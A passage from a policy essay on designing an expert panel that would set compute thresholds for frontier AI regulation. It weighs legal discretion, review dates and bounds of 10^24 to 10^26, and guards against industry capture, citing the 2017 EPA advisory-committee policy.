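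The panel could act within weeks. A range written into the law also grants discretion about as clearly as *Loper Bright* allows, so judges would have little to reinterpret. But the range would go out of date, and on the same trend legislators would have to revisit its bounds about every two years. The panel also might not use its power to amend. The European Commission can change its 10^25 threshold but never has, so the panel needs the review date as well.

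The harder objection to a panel is that industry could capture it. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to work there, or own their shares. A panel that excluded all of them would have to take the companies' word on technical questions. Officials can also use conflict-of-interest rules to choose who serves. In 2017 EPA's administrator barred scientists with EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees, while people from regulated companies could still serve. Courts ruled against the policy in 2020. Staggering members' terms and having different institutions fill the seats would slow a takeover.

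The missed-review default has a similar weakness, because a regulator that wanted a lower filter could deliberately miss the review date. The bounds limit the damage in both cases. Even a panel that the companies completely controlled could raise the filter no higher than 10^26, the threshold already in the American state laws, and the filter could never fall below 10^24.
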